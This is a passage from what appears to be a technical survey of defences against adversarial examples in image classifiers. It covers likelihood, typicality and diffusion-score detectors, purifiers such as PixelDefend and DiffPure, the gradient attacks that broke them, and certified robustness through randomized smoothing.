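Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish house numbers from adversarial examples, and their result is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that adversarial noise lowers the likelihood. But it also shows that an image from outside the training distribution can have a high likelihood, which suggests a way to evade the p-value test. An attacker could use some of the permitted distortion to reduce an image's contrast, which would offset some of the likelihood lost to the adversarial noise. A limit of 8 steps out of 255 allows contrast to fall by about 6%. Song and colleagues did not try this kind of attack.

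### Typical sets

Even a perfect model can assign its highest likelihood to an input that it almost never produces. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density at a point $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, so it is highest at the center. The squared distance of a sample from the center is a sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1, so samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the center, and nearly all of them are within 2 of that distance. The density at the center is about $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical sample, but samples almost never land near the center because the volume there is so small that the region has almost no probability.

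The shell that contains nearly all the samples is an example of a typical set. In general, the typical set consists of the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average value, the entropy $H$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a detector should check whether inputs belong to this set. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it should reject if

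$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| > \epsilon$$

This test rejects inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Its estimate of $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, and $\epsilon$ is set using batches of held-out normal images so that about 1% of normal batches fail. The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test rejected.

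| Model and training data | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test works well on batches of ten or more when the foreign images have a different average likelihood. But an attacker can submit a single image, and the test often fails even on pairs. With NotMNIST, the likelihoods of foreign and normal images overlap almost perfectly, so larger batches don't help. The same happened with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The average likelihood of the foreign images was even closer to the entropy than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject them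 without rejecting faces too.

A change to a single input is hard to detect in the Gaussian example because the log density of unchanged samples already varies, with a standard deviation of about 39. A random change of length $r$ lowers the log density by $r^2/2$ on average, so it needs a length of about 9, a sixth of a typical sample's distance from the center, to lower it by one standard deviation. Noise is easier to detect in real images because they vary little in most noise-like directions, so even a small change in those directions is large compared with the natural variation.

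The test also reduces each input to one number, its log density, so an attacker only has to match the average log density. In the Gaussian, a point with 55.4 in its first coordinate and zero in every other coordinate passes because it is at the right distance from the center, even though a sample would practically never have a coordinate 55 standard deviations from its mean.

### Density depends on the coordinates

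A better model or a cleverer threshold would still leave a more basic problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the density of a point changes with the coordinates that describe it. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $z = f(x)$, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over a larger volume, which lowers the density.

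Suppose the brightness $x$ of a pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. A file format that stores $z = x^2$ keeps the same information, but it changes the densities. A dark pixel with $x = 0.1$ has a density of 5 in the new coordinate, and a bright one with $x = 0.9$ has a density of 0.56, so the bright pixel looks nine times rarer. Storing $\sqrt{x}$ instead would make the dark pixel look rarer. Cameras and image formats often make choices like this.

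Le Lan and Dinh argue that, at least for a method with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. They show that density does depend on them. Under mild conditions, one change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything. Another can give each point almost any chosen density. A third swaps the densities of one normal point and one anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

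One of their examples uses ordinary pixel coordinates. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. A person would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. But the black pixels are spread over a range of values a thousand times larger than the white ones, so both have the same density, and a density test would flag only the dark gray ones. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it gives require 1/1001.)

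The argument applies most directly to continuous data. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number color values, and relabeling those values one for one leaves the probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but reply that the choice of categories is arbitrary too. Rounding colors to 16 levels, for instance, would merge images that PixelCNN treats as different and change the relative probabilities of images.

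Their result does not give an attacker a method either, since an attacker can change the pixels but not the coordinates the defender uses. But it does mean that low density in pixel coordinates is not in itself evidence of an anomaly. Song and colleagues' detector caught noisy images because pixel coordinates happen to suit that task, and they may not suit others.

### Dividing by a background model

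Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in the ratio of two densities, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already proposed such a method for a different reason in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They noticed that most of the likelihood of a Fashion-MNIST image comes from its black background. The share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85, and MNIST images have a lot of black.

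To remove this effect, they trained a second autoregressive model on corrupted copies of the training images, in which they had replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The corruption destroys the shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is then

$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. A low score marks an input as foreign. With Fashion-MNIST as normal data and MNIST as foreign, the AUC rose from 0.089 for plain likelihood to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. An AUC of 0.095 is much worse than guessing, since it means that the house number is the more likely image in about 90% of random pairs.

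The method worked less well on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where it raised the AUC only from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues also chose the background model's settings using other foreign data, such as NotMNIST for the clothing experiment, although they report that artificial foreign data can also be used.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested likelihood ratios on SVHN images of different brightness, using models trained on CIFAR-10. With a background model trained on blurred images, the AUC was 0.995 for very dark SVHN images, 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 for the brightest ones. With a background model trained on randomly perturbed images, the AUC at normal brightness was 0.050, far below the figure Ren and colleagues reported for the same two datasets.

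A background model is in effect a guess about what anomalies look like. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes several of the proposed repairs as ratio tests of this kind, each with its own approximation of the distribution of anomalies. One of them, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), uses an image compressor instead of a second model, and gives an image that compresses to $L(x)$ bits a background probability proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$. Plain likelihood is also a ratio test, with a background that makes every image equally probable. Meng and Chen wanted to avoid guessing the attack in advance, but a defender who uses any of these tests is still making such a guess.

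The guess matters for adversarial examples in particular. *Resultant* (2024) works out how much the ratio improves on plain likelihood, measured by the gap between the average scores of normal and foreign inputs. The improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\right]$$

so the ratio widens the gap only if the background model finds the foreign inputs more likely than the normal ones. House numbers and digits, which are simpler than the normal data, are likely to satisfy this condition. Adversarial noise makes an image harder to predict, and if it lowers the background likelihood too, the ratio narrows the gap. The compressor has the same problem, because noise makes an image file longer. A repair that works for house numbers could therefore make adversarial examples harder to detect.

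### Detectors based on diffusion scores

Newer detectors use diffusion models, which learn the score at each noise level $t$ as they learn to remove noise. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, and it points toward denser data. By Alain and Bengio's formula, the length of the score is about the reconstruction error of an ideal denoising autoencoder divided by $\sigma^2$. Like reconstruction error, it is therefore close to zero at the bottom of a valley in the density, so a detector based on it can miss inputs there.

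In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that normal images usually have shorter scores than adversarial ones, but that the two ranges overlap heavily at any single noise level. Detection accuracy also depends strongly on the noise level. Against a one-step L2 attack on ImageNet, the length of the score had an AUC of 0.48 at step 1 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, 0.88 at step 20 and 0.60 at step 100.

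Their remedy is to average the score over many noise levels:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\left[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]$$

In practice they add noise to the image at every step up to 20 for CIFAR-10 or 50 for ImageNet, compute the score each time with a pretrained diffusion model, and average. The result is a vector with as many entries as the image. If the normal data are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction, and step $t$ shrinks the image by a factor $\gamma_t$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, then an attacker's change $\varepsilon$ shifts this vector on average by

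$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The shift is proportional to the attacker's change and fades once the noise becomes large, so they stop after a few dozen steps.

The simplest detector uses only the length of $S(x)$. The full method, EPS-AD, also uses its direction. It compares $S(x)$ with the vectors of a set of normal images using a kernel, a function that is larger for more similar vectors. It flags the input if the average similarity is low. The table gives the AUC on ImageNet for three attacks at two limits on distortion.

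| Attack and limit | Score at one noise level | Length of $S(x)$ | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Iterated L2, 4/255 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 1.000 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.617 | 0.955 |
| Iterated L2, 1/255 | 0.520 | 0.546 | 0.993 |

Some of EPS-AD's advantage comes from training on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues train the kernel on 10,000 normal images and 20,000 adversarial ones from two versions of the one-step attack, with perturbations limited to 1/255. EPS-AD detects ten other attacks that were not in its training data, so it generalizes much better than the early detectors trained on adversarial examples. But the length of $S(x)$, which needs only normal data, is barely better than guessing at 1/255. The score is still essential, because the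 same kernel applied to the raw images had an AUC of only about 0.71.

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025) trains a detector using only artificial attacks, in the form of forged perturbations, and does not use a diffusion score. The detector is meant to detect any unseen attack, including physical attacks and attacks that use a generative model.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in an appendix. The attacker has access to both the classifier and the detector, and runs PGD on CIFAR-10 to maximize the classifier's loss minus $\alpha$ times the detector's statistic. With $\alpha = 0$, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the detector's AUC was 1.000. With $\alpha = 1$, the AUC fell to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time. They conclude that the detector is robust, since making an image look normal also makes it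 less likely to fool the classifier.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The AUC had already dropped to 0.935 at $\alpha = 0.00001$, and they don't report how often the attack fooled the classifier at that or any other setting between the two extremes. They also don't report how many images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector at a fixed false positive rate, which is the number a defender needs. Their iterative attacks ran for 5 steps unless they stated otherwise, and they give no other step count for this experiment. An attack like the one Carlini and Wagner ran against MagNet, with thousands of steps and no penalty for a detector score below the threshold, would be a much harder test.

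Other detectors reconstruct the image with a diffusion model and measure the distance between the image and its reconstruction, as MagNet does with an autoencoder. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports larger reconstruction errors for adversarial images than for clean ones, with an AUC of at least 0.99 against five attacks, including PGD. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) transforms both kinds of image with a diffusion model and uses the results to tell them apart.

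An attacker with a diffusion model can avoid the high reconstruction error that these detectors rely on. Images generated by a diffusion model are usually easier for such a model to reconstruct than real photographs, and DIRE, a detector of generated images, flags inputs with unusually low error. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack that generates false observations to mislead a trained agent, and reports that they evade DIRE. The paper conjectures that steering the generated images to mislead the agent also pushes them away from what the diffusion model would normally produce, which raises their reconstruction error to the level of real images. A detector that rejects only high errors would not reject an image with an error in that range.

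## Moving inputs back toward the data before classifying them

A detector that works perfectly still gives no label for the inputs it rejects. MagNet's reformer supplies one by classifying an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the input. A model that computes likelihoods allows a more explicit version of the same idea, which is to look for the most probable image near the input. Song and colleagues called this step purification. Their method, PixelDefend, tries to solve

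$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

and then passes $x^*$ to an ordinary classifier. Without the limit, the answer would be the same for every input, namely the single most probable image. If the limit is too tight, the purifier cannot undo the attacker's change. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues let each color value move by up to 16 steps out of 255, and they kept this limit against attacks of 2, 8 and 16 steps.

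### PixelDefend's greedy search

Each of the 3,072 color values has 33 candidates, so checking every image within the limit is infeasible. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which visits the color values in the order PixelCNN predicts them. At each position, it picks the value within 16 steps of the input to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. If the input value is 120, the candidates run from 104 to 136. If 110 is the most probable of these, the search writes 110, and PixelCNN uses 110 instead of 120 when predicting the next value.

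A greedy search can miss the most probable image. Suppose the first pixel has two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The search takes the first option and ends with $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, although the second would have led to $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. In practice, the purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but less probable than clean ones.

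The purifier also alters clean images, which lowered a ResNet classifier's accuracy on them from 92% to 85%. An adaptive variant leaves an image unchanged if its likelihood exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, so they concede that this variant is no longer independent of the attack.

The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of the five alterations tested, at each of three limits on the size of the change.

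| ResNet classifier | Normal images | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the iterated attack | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| Ordinary training, PixelDefend | 85% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| Trained on the one-step attack, PixelDefend | 88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |
| Trained on the one-step attack, adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

The attacks in this table targeted the classifier and did not account for the purifier. The iterated attack at 8/255 also ran for only ten steps.

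### Why an end-to-end attack seemed hard

Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together. They wrote PixelDefend's greedy search as a differentiable network and ran the iterated attack on it. The network was so deep that its gradients nearly vanished before reaching the input, and the attack returned images identical to the originals. Generating 100 of these images took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

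They had two further reasons for optimism: PixelCNN has irregular gradients, and it was trained separately from the classifier. Both also seemed to protect the likelihood test.

### Treating the purifier as the identity

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), showed that an attacker does not need the purifier's gradient at all. Write $g$ for the purifier and $f$ for the classifier. By the chain rule,

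$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla f\big(g(x)\big)$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ records how each pixel of the purified image changes with each pixel of the input. The factor $\nabla f(g(x))$ is easy to compute, since it is the classifier's gradient at the purified image. All the difficulty lies in $J_g$. But a purifier should return an image close to its input, so $g(x) \approx x$, and for the function that returns its input unchanged, $J_g$ is the identity matrix. Substituting it gives

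$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step, the attacker runs the real purifier on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses that gradient to change the unpurified image.

Substituting the identity's slope for the purifier's needs some justification, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, a purifier that rounds each color value to the nearest multiple of 16 always stays within 8 of its input, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its true gradient gives an attacker no signal. If the input changes by 32, however, the output also changes by 32. Over the distances that matter to an attacker, the identity's slope of 1 is therefore a better guide than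 the true slope. Individual steps are still inexact, so the attack may need more of them. The real purifier must also stay in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it with the identity there as well, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

When the approximation was used only in the backward computation, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues also trained a classifier on adversarial examples by Mądry's method. It kept 47% accuracy on its own, and adding PixelDefend did not improve this.

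The three reasons for optimism also fail against this attack. Vanishing gradients don't matter because the attacker never differentiates through the search. PixelCNN's rugged landscape would make it hard for an attacker to search for a probable image, but the purifier does that search, and the attacker only needs an input whose purified version the classifier mislabels. The argument about separate training applies to an attacker who must make an image both probable and misleading, as an attacker facing a likelihood detector must. PixelDefend rejects nothing, so its attacker only has to make the image misleading. As for the ten hours, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense does not become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

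### When the purifier makes the damage worse

The identity approximation assumes that the purifier returns its input nearly unchanged. An attacker can sometimes do better by exploiting the purifier's errors. Gu and Rigazio, for example, had found that their autoencoder and classifier together were easier to fool than the classifier alone.

APE-GAN uses a GAN whose generator takes an adversarial image instead of random numbers and is trained to produce an image that looks normal. Unlike MagNet's, its training uses adversarial examples, which are made with the one-step attack. Because the generator is differentiable, Carlini and Wagner could run their usual L2 attack on the generator and classifier together, and it succeeded every time. With the defense in place, the attack's average distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

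To find out why, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the images lay from the originals. The average distance was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for the repaired ones, so the generator had moved them farther away. Both distances are larger than the attack's average distortions in the same paper, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference, so only the comparison between 4.3 and 5.8 is informative. Faint lines that the attacker had drawn also became more pronounced after the repair. The generator had learned to undo one kind of change, and there was no reason to expect it to correct another.

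### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models gave purification a second start. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which deliberately adds random noise to the input and then removes it together with, ideally, the attacker's change. In the first stage, an input $x_a$ becomes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

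where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the time $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1. In the second stage, a pretrained diffusion model runs its denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0, adding a little fresh noise at each step. The classifier then labels the result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs any retraining.

If $t^*$ is too small, the noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and if it is too large, the noise destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 for attacks bounded in L-infinity and 0.15 on ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule, $t^* = 0.1$ corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 pixel scale, more than five times the attacker's limit of 8.

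"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proves that the distributions of adversarial and clean images keep getting closer throughout the noising process, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The theorem does not establish how close they get by the stopping time $t^* = 0.1$. Comparing the noise with the attack pixel by pixel overstates how well the noise hides the attack, because the noise points in a random direction and the attacker's change in a chosen one. A change of 8 steps in all 3,072 color values has a length of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 43 along that direction. The noisy image therefore still carries a clear trace of the attack, and the defense depends on the denoiser to remove it.

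A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound equals the length of the attacker's change when $t^* = 0$ and grows with $t^*$. This is a reason to keep $t^*$ small, but the theorem cannot show that purification removes any of the attacker's change, because the bound is never smaller than the distance without purification.

DiffPure looked strong when Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended classifier kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for its adversarially trained counterpart. DiffPure also held up against unfamiliar attacks. It kept 55.0% accuracy against an attack that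 shifts pixels slightly sideways, while a network trained on L-infinity examples kept 4.8%.

When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent one that adds no noise of its own, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defense stronger. The result is also a reason for caution, because randomness makes the defense harder to measure. An attacker's gradient then depends on which random numbers are drawn. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random purifications, which is called expectation over transformation. They did this with 20 samples per step.

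### Getting the gradient right

DiffPure applies a deep network many times, which amounts to thousands of layers. Ordinary training software stores every layer's intermediate results to compute a gradient, which here takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation and stores almost no intermediate results.

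Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors in the adjoint method's gradient estimate were hiding the defense's weaknesses. Only for the attacker's gradients, they replaced the long denoising process with a short one that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and differentiated directly through it. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% when the attacker used the adjoint method and 46.84% with the short process. PGD was also a stronger attack than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 63.60% with gradients from the short process.

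Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, kept the full process and solved the memory problem differently. The attacker first runs the purifier and saves only the image after each denoising step. To compute the gradient, the attacker then works backward, recomputing each step from its saved image and discarding the details before moving to the next. Memory use hardly grows with the number of steps, and they ran the attack with 1,000. They also added a loss that pushes the images at intermediate steps away from their noised counterparts, which gives part of the gradient a shorter path. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a better purifier, gives a third estimate of 45.83%.

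The identity approximation was enough against PixelDefend but is of little use against DiffPure. Lee and Kim found that it leaves DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation based on maps of how purifiers respond to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. For example, the purifier in the earlier example in the plane moved every point $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0)$, so changes to $b$ had no effect on the label. An attacker who assumed that the purifier was the identity would waste most of the effort on $b$, because the classifier was most sensitive to it.

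Attacks with weak gradients had also made other purifiers look more robust than they were. In Lee and Kim's tests, DISCO, which predicts clean colors with a small neural network, kept 47.18% accuracy against attacks using the identity approximation and 0.00% against attacks using direct gradients. A purifier that uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns low numbers to probable images, had appeared to keep 54.90% accuracy. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, differentiated through all 1,500 of its steps and reduced its accuracy to 6.08%.

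MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The steering uses a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore left out the only path from the input to the label and reported over 92% accuracy. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) restored these derivatives in *DiffBreak*, and majority-vote accuracy fell to 25–28%.

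Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found that it makes them less robust. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy under attack without purification, 58.24% with purification at $t^* = 0.1$, and 52.97% at $t^* = 0.2$. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which repeats the process eight times with increasing noise, reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10, about ten points below adversarial training with the same architecture. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training.

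### How many chances the attacker gets

A random defense can give different answers for the same input, so researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Early evaluations purified each finished adversarial image once and checked the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same image, an instance of the Nag Factor.

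Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier software for computing the gradients. For example, because of rounding, the backward computation could call the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times than the forward computation had. With their corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 17.19% if the classifier had to be right after every one of ten purifications, and 39.45% if it took a majority vote over them.

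Du and colleagues object to counting an attack as successful as soon as one purification fails while the attack is still running, because the defender's next random draw may succeed. They saved the finished adversarial images and tested each one again with 50 fresh purifications, averaging the classifier's outputs. On images from DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% under this test, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. It was 41.76% when the attack used exact gradients from Du and colleagues' own method.

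The table collects the estimates for DiffPure.

| Evaluation | Correct if | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification gives the right label | 70.64% | 44.39% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification gives the right label | 46.84% | – |
| Kang and colleagues | One purification gives the right label | 46.88% | 31.25% |
| Du and colleagues | Average of 50 purifications is right | 41.76% | 34.00% |
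| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of 8 or 10 is right | 39.45% | 29.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All 8 or 10 are right | 17.19% | 12.11% |

The ImageNet figures are all for the same classifier architecture, but on CIFAR-10 Kassis and colleagues used a larger network than the others. Most of these experiments used only 100 to 512 images because the attacks take a lot of computation, so differences of three or four points mean little. The drop from about 70% to about 40% is much larger than that. Which of the lower figures matters depends on the application. A spammer can send the same image as often as necessary, so even a test that requires ten correct answers overestimates how well the defense would work. If a system purifies each image many times and takes a vote, it gives nearly the same answer every time, and its accuracy is closer to 40%.

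How to treat randomness is still under debate, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. The debate is hard to settle because proper tests take so much computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier with only nine steps. The attack left 14.1% worst-case accuracy on 64 images and took two days on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), or about an hour and a half of GPU time per image.

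### Attacking the denoiser with smooth changes

The case for diffusion purification is that an ideal model outputs images with the same distribution as the normal data, so it should almost never output an adversarial one. Kassis and colleagues argue that this breaks down under a white-box attack. The denoising network only estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy data become denser, and an attacker who differentiates through the whole process can find inputs for which the estimates are wrong in a way useful to them. Their theorem describes this as the attacker adjusting the network's parameters, but the parameters stay fixed and only the network's behavior on the attacker's input changes. APE-GAN fails in the same way, but in one step instead of many.

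Majority voting still preserved some robustness. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the noise masking changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next. They therefore built an attack from smooth changes that affect neighboring pixels together. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each replacing every pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. The weights vary across the image, and the attacker optimizes them along with a direct change to the image. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images, instead of a norm, and sets the limit at a level where earlier work had found changes hard to notice.

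Against this attack, DiffPure with majority voting kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind it did not help, and accuracy was 0.78%. The earlier 40% still holds, but only for changes of at most 8 steps per color value. The new results weaken the claim that diffusion purification protects against unfamiliar attacks, which had been one of its main advantages over adversarial training.

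In the experiments for *TARO* (2026), DiffPure again kept 0.0% accuracy under the smooth attack on CIFAR-10, while the paper's own purifier reportedly remained much more robust. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses reconstruction error, as MagNet did, and searches for a nearby image where the expected error is low. Its white-box test uses the identity approximation with up to 200 steps and gives the attacker the random seed. It is fair to assume an attacker might know the seed, but tests with approximate gradients have overestimated the robustness of many purifiers, so PurSAMERE's high accuracies are weak evidence.

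An attack with exact gradients can still be weak. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web pages that AI agents view as images, and the attacker differentiates exactly through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. In a separate check on 10 pages, the attacker could change each color value by up to 128 steps out of 255, and two purifiers still kept accuracies of 30% and 35%. A change that large can turn any page a uniform gray, so a better attack should have pushed both accuracies lower, unless guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

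### A guarantee from noise and a denoiser

The figures so far are all upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. Adding noise and removing it can also give a provable result if the defender takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by putting a pretrained diffusion model inside randomized smoothing. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each copy, cleans it with a single denoising step, and runs an ordinary classifier on it. The final prediction is the most common label across all the copies.

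The proof needs only the noise. Suppose that a random noisy copy of $x$ gets label A with probability $p$, which is more than one half. If an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too, and the two clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$. In the worst possible case, the probability of label A falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

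where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This stays above one half, so A keeps its majority, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ on the scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. No change with an L2 norm below this radius can alter the label, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

The formula does not include the denoiser, which is there to raise $p$, because a classifier trained on clean photographs would mislabel many noisy ones. A denoiser that is easy to fool gives a lower $p$ and therefore a smaller radius, but the guarantee remains true. The proof also does not assume that normal data lie on a manifold or that adversarial examples lie off it.

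The certificate means that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker made a suspicious image by moving the original less than the radius, the original would have received the same label, but the classifier may have been wrong about both.

The radius is also small compared with the attacks above. A change of 8/255 in every color value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74, three times the radius in the example. Larger radii require a $p$ extremely close to 1, and the defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80 at $\sigma = 0.25$. If only ten copies are sampled and all get the same label, the defender can conclude with the same confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.501, which makes the radius practically zero. The ten-way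 vote that Kassis and colleagues tested on DiffPure therefore gives no useful guarantee.

Raising $\sigma$ enlarges the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides more of the image, so $p$ falls. Kassis and colleagues consider the certificates impractical because they require thousands of samples per input and cover only small L2 changes. Their own smooth attack can move the image farther than any such radius and still be hard to notice.

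## Adversarial inputs that the generative model can itself produce

The guarantee from random noise holds wherever adversarial inputs lie. Detectors and purifiers based on a model of normal data have no such guarantee, because they work only if the model cannot reproduce adversarial inputs. Even if a defender had a perfect model, one that could produce every normal image and nothing else, an input with zero reconstruction error would be a possible normal image that the classifier could still mislabel.

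### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes this testable. They trained a GAN on normal images and kept the generator $G$, whose input is called a latent code $z$. To classify an input $x$, the defender searches for the code whose image is closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

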